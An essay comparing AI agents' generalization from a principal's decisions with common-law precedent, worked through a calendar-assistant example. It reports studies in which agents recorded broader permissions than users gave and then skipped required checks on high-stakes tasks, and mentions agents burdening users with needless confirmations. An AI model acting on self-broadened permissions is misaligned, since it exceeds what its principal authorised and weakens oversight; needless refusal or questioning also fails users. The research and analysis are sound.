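# How AI agents should generalize from a principal's particular decisions to new cases

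## What does it mean to generalize from a principal's decisions?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organization, called its principal, by doing things such as answering invitations, editing files and paying bills. Few principals write down everything they want in advance. They decide matters as they come up, and the agent has to work out what those decisions imply for matters the principal has not decided. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States do something similar with the decisions of earlier courts, and have developed doctrines for it over several centuries. Lawyers call a past decision a precedent if it affects how later cases must or should be decided.

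A small example shows the difficulty. Dana has an AI assistant that manages her calendar. A vendor wants to meet on Friday, and has already moved the meeting once. The assistant asks Dana whether to accept. She answers: "Decline it, I keep Fridays for writing. I never like vendor calls anyway." The assistant declines. Over the following weeks three more invitations arrive:

- A colleague asks to meet on a Friday. Dana's reason covers this case, but her decision concerned a vendor, and one who had already rescheduled.
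- A vendor proposes a call on a Tuesday. Dana's writing day is not at stake. Only her remark about vendor calls points toward declining, and she added it after she had given her answer.
- A vendor asks for a call on a Friday, the day on which its contract with Dana's company expires. Everything Dana said fits this case, but the expiring contract is a fact she did not have in front of her when she said it.

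Dana's words alone don't settle any of these cases. Most human assistants would probably take the contract call straight to her and disagree with each other about the Tuesday call.

### Two ways to fail

If the assistant asked about every invitation, Dana would answer much the same question each week and get little from having an assistant. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure separate from getting the task wrong, since an agent can complete every task correctly and still burden its user with repeated questions and needless confirmations. In the paper's test, an agent works with each of four simulated users through 99 sessions over four simulated months. It has to learn from the users' reactions how they want it to behave, including when to ask and when to go ahead. Memory systems that retrieve stored material on demand did no better than no memory.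 A system that kept its memory in files chose the right behavior more often, but it also applied preferences in settings where they did not hold.

Asking Dana frequent questions is not even reliably safe, because a question protects her only if she reads it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

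The opposite failure is to infer too much. The assistant might conclude that Dana refuses vendor calls and decline both the Tuesday call and the contract call without telling Dana, so the contract lapses. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced this kind of error. The researchers gave agents 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for its own later use. The researchers rated 599 of these notes from five models on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. They found that 93.0% of the notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

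They then loaded the notes into fresh sessions with high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in fewer than 1% of episodes without memory and in 66 to 81% with its notes, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that the original permission did not cover, so these figures measure how much damage an overbroad note can do, not how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

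AI companies warn their models against both errors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, the model should ask. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the corresponding document for OpenAI's models, says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This advice is sound, but Dana's assistant would still have to judge whether the Tuesday call is genuinely ambiguous.

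### Decisions, instructions and standing preferences

Part of the trouble is that Dana's two short sentences serve several purposes. "Decline it" is a decision, because it settles what happens to this one invitation, and also an instruction, because it tells the assistant to do something. An instruction can cover one act or many. If Dana had said "decline every Friday invitation until June", her instruction would have covered invitations that neither of them had seen.

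A principal who says "I keep Fridays for writing" is stating a standing preference, a general wish that the agent applies to new cases without waiting for the principal to repeat it. "I never like vendor calls anyway" is harder to classify. It is general in form, but it doesn't tell the agent to do anything, and people often take vendor calls even though they dislike them.

Designers of permission systems already use a version of this distinction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates approval of a single action from a standing rule that covers later ones. It also describes Conleash, an intermediate design that reuses an earlier approval only for the same kind of operation and within stated limits on its inputs. Under Conleash, Dana's answer about one vendor would apply to a second request only if that request fell within limits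 someone had already set.

Even a genuine standing preference may apply only in some situations, and it may change over time. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, keeps a preference and a request fixed and changes only the situation, so it tests whether an assistant recognizes when the preference applies, separately from whether it remembers the preference. Li and colleagues simulated users whose preferences vary both by context and over time. Each of the four users has 14 preferences about how an agent should behave, and 18 of the 56 preferences differ between work and private life. A user might let the agent act alone on work tasks but want to approve any message to family. Each user also revises five preferences after something goes wrong. The pattern is familiar, but the researchers modeled these users on television characters, so the numbers don't estimate how often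 real people's preferences vary.

Liang and colleagues offer a notation for stating the problem more exactly. Let H be the exchange between principal and agent, and let sc(H), the scope of H, be the set of situations in which it would be right to act on what the agent learned from it. Let m be the agent's note and sc(m) the set of situations its wording covers. The note is too broad when sc(m) ⊈ sc(H), meaning it covers at least one situation that the exchange does not support. If Dana's assistant writes "Dana declines vendor calls", then sc(m) contains both the Tuesday call and the contract call.

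Keeping Dana's exact words would only partly help, because an agent can read an accurate record and still act on a broader rule than the record supports. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still skipped the required check in 10 to 60% of episodes when they had raw transcripts instead of notes.

The notation does not include a method for finding sc(H). The experimenters could take it as known because they chose cases that nobody would dispute. Permission to tidy up files without asking plainly does not extend to changing where a company's payments go. The Tuesday call is open to dispute, and to decide it the assistant has to work out the scope of a decision from a short record of it, as common-law courts do whenever a lawyer cites an earlier case.

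### How precedent works in common-law courts

In a common-law system, the law includes court decisions as well as statutes. Under the doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided"), a court must follow an earlier decision when the facts of the two cases are the same in the respects that matter. In the modern doctrine, the court must do so even if it thinks the earlier court got the law wrong.

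Most court cases create no precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out. The parties agree on the law but disagree about who did what, and the court decides whom to believe. Only a decision on a disputed point of law can guide later courts. Some of Dana's answers also only supply facts. If she replies "that call was cancelled last week", the assistant has nothing to generalize.

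A typical judgment, the text of a court's decision, has five parts. The encyclopedia illustrates them with a dispute over a trust, an arrangement in which one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). The trustee wrongfully gives away some of the property, and the beneficiary sues the recipient. The table compares that case with Dana's reply.

| Part | The trust case | Dana's reply |
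|---|---|---|
| Facts: what happened | The recipient got trust property in breach of trust, paid nothing for it, and acted in good faith | A vendor who has already moved the meeting once wants to meet on Friday |
| Issue: the question to resolve | Must the recipient give the property back? | Accept or decline? |
| Reasoning: why one answer is better | Why receiving the property as a gift matters more than the trustee's legal power to transfer it | "I keep Fridays for writing" |
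| Ruling: the answer to the issue, in terms that can apply again | Whoever receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must restore it | Not stated |
| Result: who wins, or what happens | The beneficiary wins | The assistant declines |

The assistant's difficulty comes from the gap in the right-hand column. Dana gave a result and a reason, but she never said what class of invitations she was ruling on. Her words fit "no Friday meetings", "no Friday meetings with vendors", and "no Friday meetings with vendors who keep rescheduling". It is also unclear where her remark about vendor calls belongs in the table, because it may be a second reason or just a grumble.

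Lawyers have terms for these questions. The holding of a case, or *ratio decidendi*, is the part of the decision that binds later courts. A dictum (plural dicta) is a remark in a judgment that the court did not need in order to reach its result, and it does not bind. A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Overruling a precedent ends its force, and only some courts have the authority to do so. If the assistant brings the contract call to Dana because a contract is about to expire, it distinguishes her earlier decision. If Dana announces in March that she now writes on Mondays and that Fridays are open, she overrules it.

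Whether a court may overrule an earlier decision or only distinguish it depends on the hierarchy of courts. A federal trial court in the United States must follow the court of appeals for its region, and both must follow the Supreme Court. In England, the Court of Appeal must follow the UK Supreme Court. A higher court is not bound by a lower court's decisions and can overrule them. Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions. They can overrule these in some circumstances, but they usually require more than a belief that the decision was wrong, for example that it was "plainly" wrong. A lower court can never overrule a higher court's decisions, but it may distinguish them.

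Dana's assistant is in roughly the same position as the lower court. It can decide that the contract call differs from the meeting she declined, but not that she was wrong to protect her Fridays. The ranking is less clear when an agent has several principals. Askell and colleagues list three kinds for Claude: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users of those products. The model should generally trust them in that order, but the document adds that this is not a strict hierarchy, whereas a court system could hardly work without one.

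### The comparison with adjudication

Several researchers have compared judging with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the two fields share a structure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the connection between law and alignment. Some of this research proposes that AI systems comply with the law, and some treats legal institutions as a blueprint for oversight and trust. The work closest to Dana's problem borrows lawyers' methods of interpreting rules and reasoning from cases. Feng and colleagues, and Chen and Zhang, have proposed collecting past decisions so that a model can consult them in new situations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws instead on the techniques judges use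 to interpret ambiguous statutes.

Much of this work concerns principles that a developer writes for a model with many users, so applying it to one person's passing remarks about her calendar requires care. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) find that judges and the people or programs that rate a model's outputs during training both apply broad principles to situations nobody foresaw, and both must weigh principles that conflict. But they observe that legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, with opportunities for review and correction, whereas a deployed model can repeat a questionable judgment across millions of interactions at once.

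Unlike judges, who write their reasons knowing that later courts will rely on them, Dana typed hers between two other tasks. The assistant can also ask Dana what she meant, while a later court normally cannot ask the earlier judges. It is also unclear whether her decisions bind the assistant or are only evidence of what she wants.

Some people who write rules for AI systems have reservations about using law as a guide. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, *Claude's new constitution*, says it is not meant to be "a rigid legal document". In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, contrasted an AI that repeatedly checks what its constitution requires with one that has absorbed the constitution's values and acts on them directly. Speaking for himself rather than Anthropic, he said legal interpretation matters a great deal for the first,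 but its importance is less clear for the second, which is closer to how Anthropic currently builds Claude. He called the choice between them undecided and, in some sense, an empirical question.

The comparison between agents and courts is best taken as a proposal of the same kind. It is right to the extent that an agent handles the colleague's meeting, the Tuesday call and the contract call better by using the courts' distinctions than by relying on its general sense of what Dana would want.

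## Is a past decision an order or evidence of what the principal wants?

Suppose that four months after Dana turned the vendor down, her assistant begins to suspect that she no longer needs Fridays for writing. Dana has told a friend that her manuscript is with the publisher, and she has accepted two Friday lunches. The vendor then asks again for a Friday meeting. If her old decision is an order, the assistant should decline, because she has not withdrawn it. If the decision is only evidence of what she wants, newer evidence can outweigh it, and perhaps the assistant should accept.

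### Practical and theoretical authority

Legal philosophers describe this as a difference between two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances in which someone made it are a good reason to believe it is correct. Grant Lamond's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent mentions circumstances such as who decided the case, who argued it, and what evidence and time were available. A doctor's diagnosis has this kind of authority for a patient, but loses it if the doctor turns out to have read the wrong chart. A decision has practical authority when the fact that someone made it settles what to do. If a head chef takes fish off the menu, the cooks stop serving it whether or not they agree.

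Precedents in common-law systems have practical authority. In some other legal systems, they officially have only theoretical authority. Lawyers there may cite past cases, but a court must justify its decision from legislation or other legal materials. The distinction is less sharp in practice. For example, French law on civil wrongs officially rests on five short articles of the Civil Code, but French lawyers regularly cite a vast body of cases that interpret them.

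Lamond argues that a duty to follow only correct precedents would still matter, because some disputes have no single correct answer. A court that picks one of the acceptable answers changes the law without making a mistake. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and the common law returns them to the owner, and the merits of the two sides may be equal. Common lawyers often assume instead that a precedent has to bind even when it is wrong, since courts must apply the law anyway and a duty to follow only correct decisions would add nothing. Dana's choice of Friday could easily be like the stolen goods case. If Thursday would have served her writing just as well, Friday was not the right answer until she chose it. A doctrine could bind the assistant to choices of this kind and still let it revisit her mistakes. The common law doctrine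 is stricter and requires lower courts to follow mistakes too.

Researchers who train AI systems mostly treat decisions as evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this approach and criticize it. It treats a person's choices as noisy signs of an underlying utility function, which scores how much the person values each outcome. The most common model, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a person makes choice c as

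P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing what is best for them.

An agent can use the model in reverse to infer utilities from choices. Suppose Dana's assistant thinks it equally likely that she values her Fridays, which makes declining a Friday meeting worth two units more to her than accepting, or that she doesn't, which makes declining worth one unit less. With β = 1, she would decline 88% of the time if she values her Fridays and 27% of the time if she doesn't. One refusal raises the probability that she values them from 50% to about 77%. If she answers carelessly, so that β is only 0.2, the same refusal raises it to about 57%.

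This calculation treats Dana's refusal as evidence that changes a probability, and later observations can reverse that change. The refusal never becomes an order, and the formula doesn't represent the fact that the decision was Dana's to make. The model also assumes that she had a preference about Fridays before anyone asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct many of their preferences from reasons and values, which fits the case where Thursday would have worked equally well.

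### Is the agent more like a court or a person?

Lamond observes that people do not normally treat their own past choices as binding, which casts doubt on the whole comparison with courts. They may use an old choice as a shortcut to the right answer, but they reopen the question if they come to doubt that choice. Someone who learns that two of her choices look inconsistent may reconsider them, or may decide that both were right without knowing how to reconcile them. People do treat an earlier choice as binding when somebody relied on it or had reason to expect the same again.

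So if Dana decides one Friday to take a vendor's call, she breaks no rule. Courts developed their doctrines inside institutions that give weight to their own past decisions, and Dana is not such an institution. Why, then, should a decision that does not bind her bind software that acts in her name?

The best reply is that the assistant is not Dana. Bradley and Grove, in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, use the standard distinction between horizontal precedent, a court's adherence to its own decisions, and vertical precedent, a lower court's duty to follow a higher one. Lamond's observation rules out only the horizontal kind here, so Dana may reverse herself on a whim. The assistant still has to follow her decisions, because it never had the power to settle how she spends her Fridays. Similarly, an employee whose manager changes her mind every week still has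 to carry out the manager's latest decision.

This reply is only partly right, because a lower court and an agent serve different people. A trial judge owes the litigants a decision according to law and does not work for the justices of the Supreme Court, so it doesn't matter whether the ruling would please them. Dana's assistant works for Dana, and her decisions matter to it because these are her affairs. If she has plainly changed her mind, the old decision no longer counts, whereas a high court may keep a precedent its members dislike because other people depend on it. A judge who applies a bad precedent can at least say that the legal system required it. If an assistant blocks a meeting Dana wanted because of something she typed four months ago, it has let down the only person the decision was meant to serve.

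That difference favors treating Dana's decisions as evidence, but it does not settle the matter, because serving her includes leaving her choices to her. If an assistant sets aside her decision because of what it concludes she would now prefer, it replaces her judgment with its own, even if its conclusion is correct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match a person's preferences once those preferences change, or conflict from one context to the next. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, just as we judge people by the standards of their jobs. The proposal needs more detail before we can use it to decide Dana's case. But most people would probably agree that a good human assistant doesn't drop an employer's instruction on a hunch, or keep enforcing one that looks out of date without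 saying so.

### Which reasons for following precedent survive?

Whether the assistant should follow Dana's decisions even when it doubts them depends on what following them achieves. Lawyers justify following precedent in several ways, but these justifications assume a legal system with many judges and litigants, and some are much weaker when there is only one principal.

Of the arguments for following precedent, the one from consistency most clearly weakens when applied to an agent and its principal. It holds that courts should treat like cases alike because it is unfair for one litigant to do better than another in the same position. Lamond accepts this as a reason to give past decisions some weight, but not to repeat mistakes. If an earlier litigant got more than he deserved, he was lucky, and if he got less, that does not justify giving the next one too little. Two vendors who want an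 hour of Dana's time have even less to complain about, since she does not owe them equal treatment. The argument is stronger when the principal is an organization with duties to the people it deals with. If a manager approves a refund for one customer and the company's agent refuses one to another in the same position, the second customer has a legitimate complaint.

The argument from reliance is that people plan their lives around past decisions. Lamond objects that this is circular, because people are entitled to expect an institution to follow its past decisions only if it already has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to. A company that orders stationery in January may lead the supplier to hope for another order, but the supplier isn't entitled to one. The objection also applies to outsiders such as Dana's colleagues, who may have learned that she is never free on Fridays,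 though she can change that whenever she likes. Dana's own reliance on the assistant is different, because she is relying on it to carry out an instruction, which is the reason for having an assistant at all. For example, she might promise a co-author a chapter by Monday because she assumes that the assistant is keeping Friday clear.

The argument from predictability still holds for the same reason. Lamond calls this replicability. A decision is replicable if other people who know the legal materials and the accepted ways of reasoning can judge how likely a given outcome is. He thinks this is a reason to follow even some mistaken decisions, but adds that it has to be weighed against the harm a bad decision does, which might justify letting lower courts depart from decisions that are clearly morally undesirable. Dana cannot watch her assistant all day, so she needs to know what it will do.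 If it applies her decisions until she changes them, she can work that out from what she remembers telling it, but if it acts on a running estimate of her wishes, she would have to know the estimate. A sufficiently accurate estimate would never surprise her, so the strength of this argument depends on how far the agent falls short of that accuracy.

Precedent also limits discretion, because a judge who must either follow an earlier decision or give a reason for distinguishing it has less room to decide as they please. This justification applies to agents better than the others do. It may even be stronger for agents than for judges, because a judge's office has powers of its own, whereas Dana's assistant has only the authority she has given it. There is also some evidence that agents need the limit. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, models that recorded a user's permission usually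 recorded a wider one than the user had given.

Some theorists add that courts need the power to make law so that they can improve it. Lamond points out that this is an argument for overruling precedents rather than for following them. Dana can already make and change the rules, so the argument isn't needed in Dana's case.

### Should a lower court apply the old decision or predict the next one?

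Lower courts in the United States have faced a version of the assistant's problem many times. When a Supreme Court precedent is still in force but there are strong signs that the Court would no longer stand by it, a lower court must choose between applying the precedent and ruling as it expects the Supreme Court to rule.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express, Inc.* (1989). A group of investors had signed a broker's standard agreement to settle disputes by arbitration, a private alternative to the courts, and sued anyway when their investments lost money. Under a 1953 precedent, *Wilko v. Swan*, agreements to arbitrate future claims under the Securities Act of 1933 were void. But the Court had since upheld arbitration under several similar statutes, and the court of appeals concluded that these later decisions had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence"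 and enforced the agreement. Lawyers call this anticipatory overruling, which means that a lower court stops following a precedent because it expects the higher court to overrule it.

The court of appeals had correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule *Wilko*, but all nine justices disapproved of its acting on that prediction. The five justices in the majority overruled *Wilko* and affirmed the result. They wrote, however, that a court of appeals should follow a precedent that directly applies, even when other decisions have rejected its reasoning, "leaving to this Court the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". The four dissenters, who wanted to keep *Wilko*, criticized the lower court more harshly, and Justice Stevens called its conduct "an indefensible brand of judicial activism".

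Evan Caminker, in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), called the two approaches the "precedent" and "proxy" models. Bradley and Grove call them the authority model and the prediction model. A court that follows the prediction model acts as a stand-in for the court above it. Fred O. Smith Jr., reviewing Bradley and Grove's article for Jotwell, writes that such a court would consider changes in the Supreme Court's membership, remarks at oral argument, and the views that individual justices have expressed. The model is attractive because fewer decisions end in reversal, and litigants don't have to pay for an appeal to get a result everyone expected.

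Bradley and Grove object that prediction weakens the status of existing decisions as law and often goes wrong. Smith adds a concern about "counting heads". If scattered criticism from five justices were enough to end a precedent, a decision of the Court would be no different from the opinions of its members. Judges seem to agree. In a random sample of appeals court decisions on three doctrines that the Supreme Court had come to disfavor, Bradley and Grove found that lower courts rarely try to predict. One of the three was *Chevron*, which required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. In *Chevron*'s last years, the Supreme Court often declined even to cite it, but lower courts went on deferring until the Court overruled it in 2024.

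In a more recent example, lower courts kept applying a precedent after the Supreme Court had cast doubt on it. *Humphrey's Executor*, decided in 1935, allowed Congress to limit the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. By 2025 the Supreme Court had written that one of the decision's main conclusions "has not withstood the test of time". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts what followed. President Trump removed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, and a trial court ordered her reinstatement. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's* applied directly. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and agreed to consider overruling the precedent. Even after that, the D.C. Circuit (2025) wrote in a related case that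 it had to apply *Humphrey's* "unless and until the Supreme Court overrules it". The Supreme Court overruled it on June 29, 2026.

A court that acted on the signs would have been right months early. But refusing to predict did the government little harm here, since the Supreme Court was watching and could step in at once. The authority model is easiest to defend when the superior can correct the result quickly.

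Some courts do predict, including federal courts when they must decide questions of state law. Clerkin (2021) collects cases in which federal judges predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own precedent, and ruled accordingly. The state court cannot hear an appeal from the federal one, so nobody with authority over the question will correct a ruling that follows an outdated precedent. According to *State Court Structure and Precedent* (Curtis, 2023), Kansas even allows its intermediate appeals court to overrule the state supreme court in anticipation, while California has a rule like the one in *Rodriguez de Quijas*.

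Waiting can also do serious harm. *Predicting, Up and Down*, which reports a survey of nearly 200 sitting American judges, cites *Barnette* as a case in which a lower court anticipated a change by the Supreme Court. In 1940 the Supreme Court had let public schools compel children to salute the flag against their religious beliefs. Two years later a federal court in West Virginia declined to follow that decision, and in 1943 the Supreme Court overruled its 1940 decision. If the lower court had waited, children would have kept facing expulsion in the meantime.

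### When the assistant thinks Dana has changed her mind

Under the prediction model, Dana's assistant would estimate the probability p that she now wants vendor meetings on Fridays. Let g be what she gains from a meeting she wants and l be what she loses from one she doesn't want. The assistant should accept when p·g > (1 − p)·l, that is, when p > l/(g + l). If losing a writing day is three times as bad for her as missing a meeting she wants, the assistant should accept once it is more than 75% sure she wants the meeting. Under the authority model, the assistant declines whatever p is, because the request falls directly under her decision and she has not changed it.

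The calculation is reasonable if p is accurate, but real changes of mind may be so rare that even a good predictor is usually wrong when it flags one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant is applying 100 of Dana's past decisions and she has silently changed her mind about two of them. If it detects 90% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of the decisions she still stands by, it will flag about seven decisions on average, and she will still want about five of them. Anyone trying to detect rare events faces the same problem.

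Errors under the authority model also do harm. Dana may never hear about a meeting that her assistant declined under an outdated decision. But she can foresee these errors because she knows what she decided, and she can stop them with a one-sentence instruction.

Bradley and Grove list five signals that a precedent is in disfavor. They argue that a lower court should respond only to criticism and narrowing, and only when these appear in binding decisions. The table gives a rough counterpart for Dana.

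| Signal | From the Supreme Court | From Dana | May a lower court act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | A later opinion disparages the precedent | "This Friday thing is getting silly" | Only if it is in a binding decision |
| Narrowing | A later decision limits or distinguishes the precedent | She has the assistant accept a client's Friday call | Only if it is in a binding decision |
| Silence | The Court stops citing the precedent | She hasn't mentioned writing for two months | No |
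| Change in a related area | Decisions on a nearby question seem inconsistent with it | She gives up the Thursday evenings she kept for reading | No |
| Change of method | The Court adopts an approach that undermines the precedent's basis | She resolves to be more available to people at work | No |

On this scheme, the assistant should keep declining, because the finished manuscript and the two lunches are not decisions about vendor meetings. The scheme is probably too strict when the principal is one person. Bradley and Grove exclude criticism in separate opinions because a few justices cannot act for the whole Court. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who is the only person who can change her Friday rule. If she tells the assistant that the rule is silly, she still hasn't decided to change it, since people complain about rules they mean to keep. The reason does apply when the principal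 is an organization. An agent that books travel for a firm with five partners should not drop the firm's spending limit because three of them have complained about it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, separates several ideas that people lump together as prediction. One is anticipatory overruling. Another is that a lower court should apply precedents differently because new justices have joined the Court. A third is that it should follow the general drift of an area of law, for instance when the Supreme Court keeps reversing lower courts in the same direction. The differences matter for agents. If a new manager takes over a team, the old manager's spending limit should stand until the new manager changes it, even if the new manager is known to be generous. But if Dana has reversed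 the assistant's last four Friday refusals, she has used her authority each time, and an assistant that learns from those reversals is hardly guessing about her private views.

The post also suggests that prediction might limit a judge's own judgment without being a source of law. On this view, judges should decide according to law, but should also avoid wasting litigants' time and money on decisions that a higher court will probably reverse. Dana's assistant could similarly treat her decision as still in force, and use its suspicion only to choose how to comply. It might hold the vendor's invitation until shortly before a reply is due, and say in her daily summary that it is about to decline because of her Friday decision. She could then overrule the decision with a brief reply. The D.C. Circuit similarly remarked that the Supreme Court might soon confine *Humphrey's* to purely advisory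 agencies, but that it had to apply the precedent in the meantime.

Holding the invitation does not help if Dana is on a long flight and the vendor needs an answer within the hour. The assistant is then like the federal judge with a question of state law, because the person with authority cannot correct it in time. The case for predicting what she wants is strongest here, although a wrong guess would also go uncorrected until she lands. If a provisional acceptance is easy to cancel and a refusal loses the slot for good, accepting may be more cautious, even though it departs from her decision.

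Dana could also settle the question in advance by telling the assistant to use its own judgment about old scheduling decisions that look out of date, as Kansas allows its appeals court to do, but to follow her payment decisions until she changes them herself. If the assistant then accepted the Friday meeting based on a prediction of what she wants, it would be using authority she had given it.

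## Which part of a decision binds, and which remarks do not?

An assistant that follows Dana's decisions still has to work out what she decided. It should decline the Tuesday call if "I never like vendor calls anyway" was part of her decision, but if that was a passing remark, she has decided nothing about Tuesdays. Courts make the same distinction when they separate the holding of a case from its dicta. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments very rarely identify their own holdings, and that even when one does, later courts need not follow its exact wording.

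### Could the decision have stood without it?

The traditional test is necessity. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, quotes an English chief justice, Vaughan, who said in 1673 that an opinion is no judicial opinion if the court could have given the same judgment without it, or while holding the contrary one. *Black's Law Dictionary* still defines dicta in this way. Eugene Wambaugh turned the idea into a procedure that he thought even a beginner could use. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, quote his steps from a textbook of 1894:

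1. State the supposed proposition of law carefully.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Ask whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind.

A proposition is a dictum if the decision could have been the same with that proposition reversed. Dana's remark about vendor calls looks like a dictum, because she would still have declined a Friday meeting if she enjoyed vendor calls. "I keep Fridays for writing" does not seem to be one, because reversing it removes the reason she gave for declining.

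But Wambaugh asks whether the decision *could* have been the same. Dana could have declined a meeting on a free Friday because she dislikes vendor calls, or because this vendor had already rescheduled once. On a strict reading, both of her sentences are dicta and her decision has no holding.

Courts run into the same difficulty when a decision rests on two independent grounds. Suppose a court strikes down a law because it violates two constitutional guarantees, and either violation would be enough. Reversing one finding would not change the result, because the other would still support it, so neither finding is necessary. If only necessary findings bind, both are dicta, and the court has established less than it would have by relying on one ground.

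Judge Alex Kozinski made this argument in 2001 against a colleague who had defended the necessity test. He kept the word "necessarily" but took it to mean only that the court had undeniably decided the point, which Abramowicz and Stearns call creative redefinition. The Supreme Court has long treated each of several grounds for a decision as a holding. Wambaugh himself thought that a case decided on two grounds could not be the strongest sort of authority on either, but that it had some authority on both.

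The necessity test also gives the wrong answer when a court rules broadly. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), three appeals judges struck down a law school's affirmative action program. Two of them ruled that the school could not use race to promote diversity at all. The third thought the program failed even under the more lenient rule in an earlier Supreme Court opinion, so the broad ruling was unnecessary. Abramowicz and Stearns point out that it was still the holding. If a broad reason stopped binding whenever a narrower one was available, a professor could undo a Supreme Court holding by publishing a narrower reason. Dana's assistant could always find a narrower reason for her decision too, such as the vendor's earlier rescheduling, but Dana didn't give that reason.

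Pierre Leval, a federal appeals judge, avoids much of this trouble by looking at the court's reasoning as well as its result. In *Judging Under the Constitution* (2006), he calls a proposition a dictum if replacing it with its opposite would change neither the judgment nor the reasoning that supports it. He imagines a court deciding whether three jacks beat a pair of queens. The court writes that queens beat jacks when the players hold equal numbers of them, but that three of a kind always beats a pair. If jacks beat queens instead, the three jacks would still win for the same reason, so the ranking of queens and jacks is a dictum.

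Leval's version gives a sensible answer for Dana. Reversing the remark about vendor calls gives "Decline it, I keep Fridays for writing. I quite like vendor calls", which is slightly odd but keeps both the answer and its reason. Reversing the remark about Fridays gives "Decline it, I don't keep Fridays for writing", which loses the reason. The word "anyway" still leaves some doubt, because people use it both to trail off and to add a second reason that would have been enough alone. Leval puts such extra reasons in a gray zone between holding and dictum. Later courts are less clearly obliged to follow them, because courts often give them less thought.

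### Goodhart's material facts

Judges often state their rules too broadly, and later courts have to narrow them. Arthur Goodhart therefore argued in a 1930 article that a case's holding consists of the facts the judge treated as material, together with the result. One of his examples was *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), in which a woman died of shock after she saw a car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered damages. Goodhart said the importance of her being the child's mother depended on how the judge had treated that fact. If the judge had treated it as immaterial, the estate of a bystander who died in the same way could also recover.

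When the judge does not indicate which facts are material, Goodhart presumes that facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that other facts are material.

These presumptions work badly for calendar decisions. The meeting's day, Friday, is a fact of time, so the assistant would presume it immaterial if Dana's reason had not shown otherwise. The vendor's earlier rescheduling is not on Goodhart's list, so the assistant would presume it material, unless it took Dana's silence about it as a sign that it didn't matter. Whether it mattered that the visitor was a vendor depends on how seriously Dana meant her remark about vendor calls, which is what the assistant needs to find out.

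A. W. B. Simpson made a similar objection in 1957. He argued that nobody can find the material facts first and get the legal principle from them, because the judge's statement of the principle determines which facts are material. Julius Stone added that the same fact can yield different holdings depending on how abstractly we describe it. Goodhart insisted that when a judge gives two independent grounds for a decision, both are binding, but Abramowicz and Stearns find nothing in his method that explains why.

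Lücke still thinks Goodhart's theory is the best available, provided that "material" means important for justifying the decision. With that change, the theory works reasonably well for Dana's refusal. She justified it by the day and made no use of the rescheduling, so only the day is material.

### Why remarks beyond the case get less weight

The classic explanation comes from *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). The Constitution gives the Supreme Court original jurisdiction, the power to hear a case first, when a state is a party. Virginia was a party in *Cohens*, but the case had reached the Court from a Virginia court. The state's lawyers argued that the Court could not review it, quoting *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), where the Court had written that granting one kind of jurisdiction can rule out another.

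Chief Justice John Marshall had written *Marbury* himself. In his *Cohens* opinion, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*, he replied that *Marbury* had decided only whether Congress could add to the Court's original jurisdiction, and that some of its language went far beyond that question. Later courts may respect such language, he wrote, but should not let it control a case in which "the very point is presented for decision". He reasoned that a court considers the question before it carefully and fully, but considers other principles only as they relate to that question, and "their possible bearing on all other cases is seldom completely investigated".

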